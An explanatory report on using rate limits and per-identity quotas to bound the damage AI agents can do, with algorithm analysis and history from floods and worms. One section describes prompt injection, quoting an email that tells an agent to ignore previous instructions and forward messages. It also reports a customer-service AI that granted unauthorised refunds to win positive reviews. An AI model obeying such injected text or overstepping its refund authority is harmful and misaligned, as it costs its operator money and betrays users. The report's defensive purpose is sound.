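# Rate limits and per-identity quotas as a cap on what AI agents can do

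## What it means to cap an agent's action rate

A rate limit caps how many actions a party may take in a given time, such as five password attempts a minute or a thousand requests an hour. Websites, networks and data centres have long used rate limits, mostly to keep their machines from overloading. A program that exceeds one usually has its request refused (on the web, with error 429, "Too Many Requests"). AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. An agent that can make payments, delete data or send messages can do damage with each action, so a rate limit might also limit the damage. Whether it does depends on which actions the limiter counts, whom it counts them against, and how easily one party can get several allowances.

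### How an agent acts

Anthropic's policy paper *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to accomplish a task, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person. An agent filing receipts from a business trip would transcribe each photograph, extract the amount and vendor, assign a category and submit the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flagged a hotel bill as too high, the agent might ask permission to look up the expense policy and then try again. The paper lists four parts of such a system: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files, sites and systems the agent can reach).

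The model only produces text. It affects the world when it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed form that other software recognises and executes. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, give the example of a tool that a to-do website could offer to visiting agents. The tool has a name, a one-sentence description and one required input, the text of the new item. The model supplies the name and the text, and a function on the page adds the item to the list and returns a short confirmation, which the model reads before its next step. A refund tool would be similar, with an order number and an amount as inputs.

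Ordinary software sits between the model's output and its effect, and a limiter can be placed there. The limiter counts calls and blocks some of them, without having to interpret the model. Each call is an action, but only some actions are consequential, meaning they change something outside the agent and are hard or impossible to undo. Payments and deletions are consequential, unlike order lookups.

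How much an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), by the network company Cloudflare, shows this with a pizza-ordering agent built in stages. With only the model, the program answered a request for a pepperoni pizza with a plan and instructions, but ordered nothing. Once the engineers connected it to a remote browser, it could open a menu and list five pizzas with their prices. A further version gave the agent the whole task, and it lacked only a means of payment.

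### Speed, hours and copies

A person ordering that pizza makes about five clicks, which Cloudflare puts at one every ten seconds. A program in a data centre could make all five requests in one second, fifty times as fast. That is for one agent, and Cloudflare is concerned about many thousands running at once. The fifty-fold figure is illustrative, not measured. A language model does need time to compute each step, but this only weakly limits its action rate. Galilee and colleagues describe agents that call tools by writing code, and a few lines of code can repeat a call as often as the agent chooses.

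Agents also work through the night, and they are easy to copy. Anthropic's coding product already hands parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of the model that work in parallel. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a coordinating agent passes subtasks to specialised agents that share a memory. A human clerk can issue only so many refunds in a shift, and a company that wants twice as many has to hire another clerk. Businesses have relied on that limit, though nobody designed it, and it disappears when software does the clerk's job.

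Human supervision only partly fills the gap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in afterwards. Stepping in takes time, and a rate limit caps how much the agent can do before someone does.

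The same study gives a rough idea of how many actions would need a cap. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and had a model classify them. About 0.8% of the calls, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Around 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and agents have spread a good deal since. But if the 0.8% figure is roughly right, a limit on irreversible actions alone would leave most of an agent's work unrestricted.

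### A refund and the places it passes

Suppose a retailer runs 200 customer-service agents, each of which can read orders, send emails and issue refunds of up to $50. This setup is not unusual. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, in which nearly two-thirds already had such agents running, while 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The $50 ceiling limits the size of each refund but not how many refunds the agents can issue.

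To issue a refund, a retailer's agent first presents a credential, a secret or signed document that proves an identity. The identity is whatever the limiter counts calls against, which could be a network address, a key, an account, a single agent, the customer being served or the retailer as a whole. The call may then go through a gateway, a server between agents and their tools that all tool calls are meant to pass through. If another company handles the payments, the call next reaches that company's edge, the servers at the boundary of its network that every request passes through before it takes effect. The origin, the server that carries out the refund, is behind the edge. A limiter can work at any of these points.

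A quota is the allowance that a rate limit gives to one identity. The retailer's 200 agents have 200 quotas if the hourly refund limit applies to each agent, but they share one if it applies to the retailer. A quota is often tracked with a token bucket, which refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each action removes tokens, which allows short bursts while limiting the long-run average.

### Capacity, fairness and harm

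Most rate limits exist to protect capacity. According to Cloudflare, websites try to be permissive, but their bandwidth, processing power, memory and storage are finite. A site under strain can slow down or block everybody, which also hurts honest visitors, so operators prefer to restrict particular users or groups first. Per-user limits are also an established way to share resources fairly, because they keep one heavy user from crowding out the others. Data centres, for example, divide their resources among tenants according to what each has contracted for.

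Whether rate limits can also bound the harm agents do is much less settled. There are precedents, such as caps on login attempts, which hinder attackers who try out stolen passwords, although Cloudflare points out that they also make logging in worse for everyone else. But a limit that works well for managing capacity may work badly for bounding harm, for several reasons.

Server load is a poor guide to damage. A refund and an order lookup may put about the same load on the server, but only the refund loses the retailer money. Load also goes away when the requests stop, whereas losses add up, so improper refunds too infrequent to strain any machine can still drain an account over a few months. And a provider can solve a capacity problem by charging for extra use. Galilee and colleagues imagine a nonprofit data provider that blocks visitors who exceed their rate limits but lets them pay to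 get unblocked, and spends the proceeds on the extra load. Selling higher limits is sensible for data, but no retailer would sell a fraudster a larger allowance of fraudulent refunds.

What makes the idea attractive anyway is some very simple arithmetic. Suppose a limiter lets through at most N consequential actions a day, and no single action can cost more than h. Then the day's loss is at most N × h, whatever went wrong inside the model, and no one has to predict or explain its behaviour to know this. The bound rests on three assumptions:

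- every consequential action passes the limiter;
- h really is a ceiling on the cost of one action;
- the party in question holds only one quota.

If it holds k of them, the bound becomes k × N × h.

### How much of this traffic exists

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (September 30, 2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is now automated, and that AI agents are its fastest-growing part. More than 20% of the web is behind that network.

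Most automated traffic, however, does not come from agents. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* distinguishes an agent, which visits a site to complete a job and often has a human waiting, from a training crawler, which collects content for building models. Crawlers account for much of the total. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. A training crawler can overload a server by reading pages, but it does not take actions such as issuing refunds.

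In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and classed 44% as bots and 0.2% as agents that browse and act for a person. Packer's detection service is two months old and has a few dozen customers, so the sample is limited, and sites with bot problems are probably over-represented. Cloudflare reports a higher bot share for page fetches, 60% or more, largely because Packer counts only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript. Among requests for JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, Cloudflare's figure is 39%.

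The 0.2% is growing fast. The security firm HUMAN found that agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and roughly eight times its August level (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). Much of the growth comes from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, which sent 59% of October's agent requests. But traffic from other agents also grew. DataDome, a rival firm, saw requests from agent-driven browsers rise from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, and they more than tripled even without Muse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

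What these agents do on a site affects harm more directly than how many there are. In HUMAN's data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached checkout. Microsoft's analytics service Clarity, which Packer cites, found that 25% of agent sessions reached checkout and 20% submitted a form. These results are closer than they look, because a session can contain dozens of requests and only the last few need involve a purchase. In both datasets, agents are a small share of visitors, but a fair number of them come to do more than browse. A limit tuned to traffic volume would barely affect them. None of these figures include agents like the retailer's, which call their own company's systems and never appear as website visitors.

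### Faulty, hijacked and hostile

How well the bound of N × h holds up depends on who is choosing the actions and who is choosing the identities.

The mildest case is a faulty agent with an honest operator. Anthropic names misreading a user's intent as a basic risk of agents, and Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* gives a secondhand account of a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. The retailer's 200 agents could fail in a similar way, and if they all run the same model on the same instructions, they could all fail together. But the retailer wants the limit to work. It assigns the identities and has no reason to create spare ones. The cap has to limit losses until the retailer finds the fault and corrects it.

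An agent can also follow someone else's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material that the agent has to process. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the agent reading the inbox to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to the attacker. For the retailer, it could be a customer complaint that tells the agent to pay the maximum refund. The operator is still honest and still controls the identities, but the attacker now chooses the actions, and will presumably choose the most harmful ones the quota allows. Past behaviour then no longer helps predict the loss, so the retailer has to plan for the full N × h. If the same complaint reaches all 200 agents, it has to plan for 200 times that amount, unless the agents share a quota. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors for them, but concedes that these defences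 together are no guarantee, and a cap still limits what the agent can do when they fail.

The hardest case is an operator who means harm. Cloudflare expects AI platforms to become a significant source of attacks by their own users, and Lazer and colleagues argue that the planning, memory and tool use that help defenders also speed up an attacker's reconnaissance, break-ins and deception. In the retailer's case, this operator is an outsider whose agents pose as a crowd of customers and each ask for a refund of less than $50. A limit per customer account does little if accounts are easy to open, because the attacker chooses k, however low the retailer sets N and h. A limit per network address also hits honest customers, because agents on one platform share a narrow range of addresses and run on the same software. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery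 infrastructure, where one user's agent looks much like another's.

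## How token buckets, leaky buckets and window counters work

The bound N × h applies only if something limits an agent to N actions. Network engineers developed most of the algorithms that do this in the 1980s and 1990s, to stop one sender from flooding a shared line. All of them are short, and any of them will usually do for ordinary web traffic. The choice matters more for refunds, because some of these algorithms can let through about twice the limit in an hour.

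### The token bucket

A token bucket keeps two numbers for each identity: how many tokens are left, and when the limiter last updated that figure. The designer sets the refill rate r and the maximum b. When an agent requests an action that costs c tokens, the limiter does the following:

```
at the start:
    level = b
    last  = current time

for a request of cost c at time t:
    level = min(b, level + r * (t - last))
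    last  = t
    if level >= c:
        level = level - c
        allow the action
    else:
        refuse it
```

The limiter calculates the refill from the elapsed time when the next request arrives, so nothing has to run between requests. The `min` discards any tokens above b, so an agent that has been idle for a month cannot save up a month's worth of actions. A refused request uses no tokens. *Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002) gives the same rule for internet routers, where each packet uses tokens equal to its size.

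For example, a refund agent's bucket might gain r = 10 tokens an hour, or one every six minutes, and hold at most b = 20. Each refund uses one token. At 9:00 the bucket is full and the agent issues 5 refunds, which leaves 15 tokens. By 9:12 the bucket has gained 2 and holds 17. The agent requests 18 refunds at once, and the limiter allows 17 and refuses the last. A request at 9:15 also fails because the bucket holds only half a token, but one at 9:18 succeeds.

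A simpler rule, one refund every six minutes, would have the same long-run average, but it would penalize small irregularities in timing. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the example of a sender whose packets are due every millisecond. If one packet comes half a millisecond late and the next comes on time, a rule of one packet per millisecond would hold back the second, although the sender is still within its average. Customers' complaints are at least as irregular as packets, so a refund agent must be allowed to issue some refunds in quick succession.

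### The guarantee

Pick any interval of length T and let n be the number of actions, each costing one token, that the limiter allows in it. Then

level at the end = level at the start + tokens added − n.

The level at the end cannot be below zero. The level at the start is at most b, and the bucket gains at most rT tokens in the meantime. It follows that

n ≤ b + rT.

This bound holds for every interval, whenever it begins and whatever the agent did before. *Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for reserving network capacity, requires senders to keep to the same bound "over all time periods".

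The converse is also true, as Le Boudec and Thiran (2022), in *Network Calculus*, prove: if an agent's requests already stay within b + rT over every interval, the bucket refuses none of them. The proof is worth a look because it explains how one number can police every interval at once. Write u(t) for the tokens missing from the bucket at time t, and A(s, t) for the number of actions allowed between s and t. Then

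u(t) = max over all s ≤ t of [A(s, t) − r(t − s)].

The number of missing tokens equals the most by which use has exceeded what the rate r allows over any period ending now. That maximum occurs over the period since the bucket was last full, because no refill has been wasted since then. The limiter therefore refuses an action exactly when allowing it would break the bound for some interval, and it needs no record of past actions.

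For the refund agent, 45 minutes gives 20 + 10 × 0.75 = 27.5. Refunds come in whole numbers, so at most 27 can pass. At up to $50 each, that is $1,350. An agent can actually reach this figure by issuing 20 refunds immediately and then one every six minutes. Other intervals work out as follows:

| Interval | Most refunds | Most money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | $1,000 |
| 45 minutes | 27 | $1,350 |
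| 8 hours | 100 | $5,000 |
| 24 hours | 260 | $13,000 |
| 7 days | 1,700 | $85,000 |

If the retailer notices the fault within 45 minutes, about three quarters of the worst-case loss comes from the burst, but if the retailer takes a week to notice, nearly all of the loss comes from the refill rate.

A designer who finds $1,000 in the first minute too much can add a second bucket and require every refund to pass both. Le Boudec and Thiran show that the lower of the two buckets' limits then caps the number of actions over any interval. Suppose the second bucket holds only 3 tokens but gains one every minute. Over five minutes it allows 3 + 5 = 8 refunds, where the first bucket alone would allow 20, so the worst case for that period drops from $1,000 to $400. Over 45 minutes the first bucket has the lower limit, and the total stays at 27. Internet and telephone standards use such pairs to limit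 a sender's peak rate and average rate separately.

Actions can use different numbers of tokens. If tokens stand for dollars, the equivalent bucket has b = $1,000 and r = $500 an hour, and the bound applies to the total paid out. Bernet describes two ways to handle an action that needs more tokens than the bucket holds. A strict bucket, like the one in the code above, refuses the action. A loose bucket allows it if the level is above zero, lets the level go negative, and then refuses everything until the refill brings the level back above zero. With $10 left, a strict bucket refuses a $50 refund, while a loose one pays it, drops to −$40 and blocks further refunds for nearly five minutes.

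Strict and loose buckets have the same long-run average, but a loose bucket can exceed b + rT by almost the number of tokens one action requires. This excess is trivial for packets but defeats the purpose if the action is a $40,000 transfer, so a cap on harm should be strict. However, a strict bucket never allows an action that requires more than b tokens, no matter how long the agent waits.

### Leaky buckets

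Jonathan Turner described a closely related method, the leaky bucket, in 1986. The network keeps a counter for each user, raises it whenever the user sends a packet, and lowers it at a steady rate. It discards any packet that takes the counter over a threshold. The name comes from picturing the counter as the water level in a bucket, which rises with each packet and falls as water drains through a hole in the bottom.

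Telephone companies were then planning networks that would carry calls, video and computer data over the same lines, in small packets of equal size called cells. Customers would contract for a certain rate, and the network would have to check that they kept to it. Berger, Eckberg and colleagues (1990) analysed the leaky bucket and compared it with other ways of monitoring traffic. The leaky bucket became the standard method in Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), the technology the companies meant to use for these networks.

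When a leaky bucket is used as a meter, its water level equals the number of tokens missing from the matching token bucket. A token bucket of size 20 with 17 tokens left corresponds to 3 units of water. Given the same r and b, the two allow and refuse the same actions, provided that a refused action adds no water. In Turner's wording, the counter goes up before the network discards the packet. Under that rule, an agent that kept retrying would keep its own bucket full and stay blocked. Later standards leave the level unchanged after a refusal.

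Engineers also use "leaky bucket" for a queue in which requests wait and leave at a fixed rate. Bernet mostly uses the term this way and calls the meter a "token bucket", whereas Le Boudec and Thiran call the meter a "leaky bucket". Anyone reading a rate limiter's documentation has to check whether the term refers to the queue or the meter.

If an agent requests 20 refunds at once, a full token bucket with b = 20 allows them all immediately, while a queue that releases 10 an hour releases the first at once and the twentieth after an hour and 54 minutes. At most 1 + rT refunds leave the queue in any interval of length T, so at most 8 refunds, or $400, leave in 45 minutes. During the wait, someone can review the queue and cancel refunds that should not be in it. If nobody does, the retailer still pays all 20, and the queue has only delayed the loss. The queue also delays legitimate bursts,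 and customers who were promised a refund may not like waiting almost two hours.

### Storing a single timestamp

ATM networks had to make this check for every cell on every connection, which rewarded simplicity. ITU (2004), the telecommunications standards body's recommendation on ATM traffic control, sets out the generic cell rate algorithm, in one form as a leaky bucket and in another as a schedule. The schedule needs only one stored number per identity, the time at which the next action would be due if the agent spaced its actions evenly. The gap between evenly spaced actions is g = 1/r, and a tolerance, τ, fixes how early an action may come:

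```
at the start:
    due = 0

for a request at time t:
    if t < due - τ:
        refuse it
    else:
        due = max(t, due) + g
        allow the action
```

The refund agent's gap g is 6 minutes. To match a bucket of size b, the tolerance τ must satisfy b = τ/g + 1, so for b = 20, τ is 19 gaps, or 114 minutes. If the agent has been idle and issues 20 refunds at 9:00, each one moves the due time forward by six minutes, to 11:00 in total. For the twenty-first, the limiter subtracts 114 minutes from 11:00 and refuses the refund until 9:06. A token bucket emptied at 9:00 would also have its next token at 9:06.

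Le Boudec and Thiran prove that the two always agree when every action costs the same. One of their examples shows that the tolerance lets a sender stay slightly ahead of schedule indefinitely but not keep getting further ahead. Cells are due every 10 time units and may be up to 2 units early. Those arriving at 0, 10, 18, 28, 38 and 48 all pass, since each one from 18 onwards is exactly 2 units early. The next is due at 60 but arrives at 57, and the algorithm rejects it because it is 3 units early.

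The `max` does the same job as the cap at b in a token bucket. After a long idle period, the due time is in the past, so the algorithm restarts the schedule from the present and the agent gets no credit for the idle time. If actions have different weights, the limiter has to move the due time by c × g for an action of weight c and adjust the test to match. The certificate issuer Let's Encrypt uses the algorithm for its quotas.

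### Counting in windows

Many rate limits use a simpler method called a fixed window. The limiter counts actions, refuses any above the limit, and resets the count to zero at the start of each hour. The reset is its weakness. With a limit of 20 an hour, a limiter working as designed lets an agent issue 20 refunds just before 10:00 and another 20 just after, which makes 40 refunds, or $2,000, within moments.

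Telephone engineers knew the problem as the "jumping window". Castelli, Forcina and Tonietti (1992) modelled a steady sender whose cells were delayed irregularly by other traffic. They set a jumping window and a leaky bucket to tolerate those delays, and concluded that the leaky bucket controlled the sender more tightly. Most websites can tolerate a double burst once an hour, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent can exploit it just by knowing when the count resets.

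One remedy is to record the time of every action and count those in the past hour. *A comparison of the sliding window and the leaky bucket* (1995) defines this exact sliding window by its guarantee that no interval of the chosen length contains more than the set number of arrivals. Of the algorithms here, it enforces "20 an hour" most literally. To do so, it has to store up to 20 timestamps, or up to 5,000 if the limit is 5,000 an hour.

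That cost put Cloudflare off when it built a rate limiter for its customers' sites in 2017. Its engineer Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes a compromise that needs two counts, one for the current window and one for the window before:

estimated rate = previous count × (share of the previous window still within range) + current count.

Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute. A visitor made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still lies within the past 60 seconds, so the estimated number of requests in those 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. One more request would put the visitor over the limit.

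The formula assumes that the 42 requests were spread evenly over the previous minute. Cloudflare tested it on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources. The limiter wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests (about 12,000), and the estimated rate differed from the true one by 6% on average. The limiter let through three sources that were over their limit, each by less than 15%. It blocked no source under its limit.

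These results are good for protecting web servers, but they describe the traffic that happened to arrive, and someone who knows the formula can get far more requests past the limit than that traffic did on average. Suppose the limit is 20 refunds an hour and an agent that has been idle since before 9:00 issues 20 refunds at 9:59. At 10:00 the estimate is still 20, so the agent can't immediately issue another 20, as it could with a fixed window. But the estimate then falls by one every three minutes, as if the 20 refunds had been spread over the whole hour, and each time it falls the agent can issue another. By 10:57 it has issued 19 more, for a total of 39 refunds in 58 minutes, with no error in the code.

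Cloudflare decided against a leaky bucket for two reasons. First, its customers would have had to set both an average rate and a burst, which Desgats notes are not always easy to tune. Second, Cloudflare's servers shared their counts through a simple database that could read a number, write a number or add one to it. A leaky bucket has to read the level, test it and write the new level without interruption. Otherwise, two servers can both read that one token is left and both use it. The database offered a way to detect such collisions, but during an attack many requests would have been updating the same counter, and most of the updates would have failed.

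Neither reason applies well to consequential actions. A retailer sets limits for only a handful of action types, so it can take the time to choose two parameters for each. It also counts far fewer events. At eight bytes per timestamp, 5,000 page requests take up 40 kilobytes for each visitor, whereas 20 refunds take up 160 bytes. Cloudflare's design also updates the counts in the background so visitors do not have to wait, and it blocks a visitor only after the count has crossed the threshold. A few extra page views in the meantime do little harm, but each extra refund could cost the retailer $50.

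### Which one suits a cap on harm

The table compares the algorithms with each set to "20 an hour", which for the token bucket means b = 20 and r = 20.

| Algorithm | Stored for each identity | Most at once | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, or leaky bucket as a meter | a level and a time | 20 | 40 |
| Generic cell rate algorithm | one timestamp | 20 | 40 |
| Leaky bucket as a queue | the waiting requests | 1 | 21 |
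| Fixed window | one count and the window's start | 40 | 40 |
| Exact sliding window | up to 20 timestamps | 20 | 20 |
| Cloudflare's sliding estimate | two counts | 20 | 39 |

The token bucket can allow 40 refunds in an hour because a full bucket allows 20 immediately and refills with 20 more over the next hour. An operator who wants no more than 20 in any hour has to choose a bucket size b and an hourly refill r that add up to 20. If both are 10, the agent can issue only 10 refunds at once.

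The token bucket, either in its usual form or as a single timestamp, is the best default for capping harm because it lets a retailer limit initial and continuing losses separately. With $50 refunds, a burst size of b limits what an agent can lose before anyone has time to react to $50 × b, and a refill rate of r per hour limits further losses to $50 × r per hour until someone stops it. An exact sliding window uses one number for both, so a retailer that allows 100 refunds a day also allows 100 in the first minute. It is still the better choice where a contract or law fixes a total for every period of a given length, and its memory use is not a problem because consequential actions are rare. A queue makes sense for actions that can wait, provided that someone reviews them before they go out. Fixed windows and Cloudflare's estimate are fine for protecting servers, but an operator who uses either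 to cap losses should budget for twice the stated limit.

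## What rate limits have done against floods, worms, password guessing and crawlers

A token bucket or a window counter holds one identity to its limit. On the internet that identity has usually been a machine or a network address, and the results have varied widely. One limiter stopped a fast-spreading worm in a quarter of a second, but a flood of 2.45 billion requests in April 2026 stayed under every limit it encountered.

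### Floods

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send a site so many requests that honest visitors cannot get through. Most of the machines belong to people who don't know that an attacker has added their router, camera or computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

Suppose m machines together send a site Q requests a second, split evenly, and the site allows each machine L requests a second. The limit blocks requests only when Q/m is greater than L. Even then, m × L requests a second get through, and the site stays up only if it can serve that many.

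The number of machines and the request rate varied widely across three large floods. In 2023, attackers using a method called Rapid Reset reached 201 million requests a second with only 20,000 machines, according to Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023). Google saw the same method reach 398 million, as TechTarget's *'Rapid Reset' DDoS attacks exploiting HTTP/2 vulnerability* reports. In December 2025, a campaign against Cloudflare's network peaked at 205 million (The Hacker News, 2026). The network's entire normal load averages 81 million a second, according to Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*. Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru, the botnet linked to that campaign, had one to four million machines, though not all of them necessarily took part. The April 2026 flood hit a site that publishes its users' content. DataDome (2026), which defended the site, counted 1.2 million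 addresses and a peak of 205,344 requests a second, about a thousandth of the December figure.

| Flood | Peak requests a second | Sources | Requests a second from each | Left after a limit of one a second per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Reset, 2023 | 201 million | 20,000 | about 10,000 | 20,000 |
| December 2025 | 205 million | 1–4 million | 51–205 | 1–4 million |
| April 2026 | 205,344 | 1.2 million | 0.17 | 205,344 |

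A site that can serve 50,000 requests a second would survive the first flood with this limit in place. The limit would also remove at least 98% of the December flood, but what remained would still be 20 to 80 times what the site can handle. It would do nothing against the April flood, because each address sent only about one request every nine seconds over the full five hours, which is slower than many people browse. The site would have to limit every visitor to one request every 24 seconds to get that flood down to 50,000 a second, and loading a single web page often takes dozens of requests.

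Rapid Reset also shows how a limit can fail by counting the wrong thing. HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, lets a browser send many requests over one connection, and servers commonly allow 100 to be open at a time. The attackers cancelled each request right after sending it, which freed its place for another. When Cloudflare reproduced the method, one packet carried 525 requests to a server with a limit of 100, and the server registered no violation. The limit applied only to open requests, but the server also had to do work for the cancelled ones. A retailer would make the same mistake if it limited how many refunds an agent could have in progress instead of how many it could issue.

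Refusing requests takes capacity too. Cloudflare's blocking software sat behind another program that first had to decrypt each request and pass it on, and the flood filled the connection between the two. About 1% of requests failed in the first wave, and around 12% for a few seconds at the worst point. Cloudflare responded by blocking attacking addresses earlier, as they connected. That system needs a few seconds to take full effect, which matters because the attacks described in Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reach full strength almost instantly and stay there for only 30 to 70 seconds. A cap on refunds hardly has this problem, since even 200 hijacked agents would send far fewer requests than a botnet.

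Stricter limits can also hurt honest visitors. During the 2023 attacks, Cloudflare cut the number of open requests it allowed per connection to 64, unaware that browsers would send up to 100 before receiving the server's limit. Some pages with many images made a browser send 100 requests at once. The server rejected 36 of them, which triggered a second safeguard against abuse that closed the connection, and the page failed to load. Once Cloudflare noticed the problem, it raised the limit to 100.

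Addresses worked poorly as identities in these attacks. Many that appeared in the 2023 attacks were gone soon afterwards, so a long block would mostly have hit whoever used the address next. In the April 2026 flood, the traffic came from 16,402 separately run networks, and the largest source sent only 3% of it, so blocking whole networks would not have helped much either. The attacker also paused between waves, which DataDome thinks gave counters of the site's total traffic time to reset. DataDome says it stopped the flood by looking for inconsistencies, such as a program that identified itself as a particular browser but set up its encrypted connection differently from that browser. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but the figures on addresses don't depend on whether its method worked.

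In some floods the source addresses are forged. A web request needs a two-way connection, so the sender must be able to receive replies at the address it gives. Simpler protocols don't require this. Cloudflare (2026) describes attackers who send small queries to public servers with the victim's address as the return address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. A server that counted queries per address would attribute them all to the victim.

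Police have tried to reduce the number of sources instead. Cloudflare recorded 251 attacks above one terabit a second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and suggests that dismantling four large botnets early in the year may explain the drop. But the second-quarter count was more than six times the first quarter's, so the takedowns cannot be the only factor. The number of hostile web requests hardly changed. Cloudflare blocked 14.4 trillion in the third quarter, compared with an average of 14.8 trillion a quarter in the first half of the year.

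### Worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. In the early 2000s, worms spread faster than people could respond. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed slowing them at the machines they had already infected. An infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly reconnects to ones it contacted recently. Limiting connections to new machines should therefore slow the worm and barely affect normal work.

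Twycross and Williamson, in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built and tested this design at Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 2003. The throttle runs on the sending machine and keeps a list of up to five addresses:

1. A connection to an address on the list goes out immediately.
2. A connection to a new address also goes out immediately if the list has a free place, and the address joins the list.
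3. Any other connection waits in a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, together with any others to the same address. That address replaces the oldest one on the list.
5. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections.

This is a leaky bucket used as a queue, with one new address leaving each second, plus the alarm in the last step. Healthy machines rarely had more than a few connections waiting, so a long queue almost certainly meant a worm. A mistaken delay does little harm because the connection still goes through after a second or two.

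If a worm tries s new addresses a second, the queue grows by s − 1 a second, so it should reach 100, and the worm should be stopped, after roughly 100/(s − 1) seconds. The table compares this estimate with the average times that Twycross and Williamson measured for a harmless test worm and two real ones.

| Worm | Attempts a second | Estimated time to stop | Measured time | Connections that got out |
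|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.7 s | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.8 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The throttle stopped more aggressive worms sooner. The fast worms filled the queue sooner than estimated, perhaps because they sent their attempts in bursts. The throttle also counted every retry as a new attempt, which may also have contributed.

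The throttle would be much less effective against a slower worm. A worm that tried two new addresses a second would run for 100 seconds before the throttle blocked it. At one a second, the queue would never grow, and the worm could contact 86,400 machines a day from each one it infected.

Whether that is slow enough depends on how quickly people clean the infected machines. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected about 360,000 machines, or roughly one for every 12,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. If each copy could try only 10,000 random addresses before someone removed it, it would infect 0.84 other machines on average. Because that is less than one, the outbreak would die out. At one address a second, a copy tries 10,000 in under three hours, so the rate limit can end an outbreak only if people clean the infected machines within that time.

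Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable machines, ten times for each setting. Without throttles, the worm took just over 20 minutes on average to infect all 16. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time. With three quarters throttled, the worm had reached only about half the machines after 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70. With every machine throttled, it didn't spread at all. Its traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines were throttled and by about 90% when three quarters were.

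The result at 50% may be weak partly because the network is small enough for a single unthrottled machine to try every address quickly. On a large network, simple theory predicts a steadier benefit. If throttles stop a fraction q of the infected machines from spreading the worm, the early outbreak grows at 1 − q times its normal rate. Throttling half the machines then doubles the time the worm needs to spread, throttling three quarters quadruples it, and throttling 90% makes it ten times as long.

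Placing the limit inside the network avoids having to install it on every machine. In 2004 models and simulations of worm outbreaks, limits on individual machines or on the routers at a network's edge slowed a worm only in proportion to how many of them had the limit. A limit on the backbone routers, which carry traffic between networks, worked about as well as one on every machine whose traffic crossed them. It is also harder for a worm to tamper with a router than with a throttle running on the machine it has infected.

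The throttle had little effect on normal traffic in HP's early trials. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no slowdown, and when Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded office traffic through a simulator, the throttle flagged none of it as a worm. These were preliminary results from one company. HP's later manual for its network switches lists exceptions, including file-sharing programs and network-management scanners, because they contact many machines in a burst, as a worm does.

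Other researchers looked for something better to count than new addresses. Worms that pick addresses at random mostly get no answer, so in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) tied each machine's allowance to how often its new contacts answer. Their limiter deducts one credit for each new contact and adds two if the contact answers. A busy but healthy machine therefore keeps gaining credits, while a worm soon runs out. Programs run by people also usually look up a name such as example.com before they connect, which random scanning doesn't do. In *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms*, Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several schemes on real traffic from a sizable network and found that limits based on these lookups made substantially fewer errors than those based on other traffic statistics.

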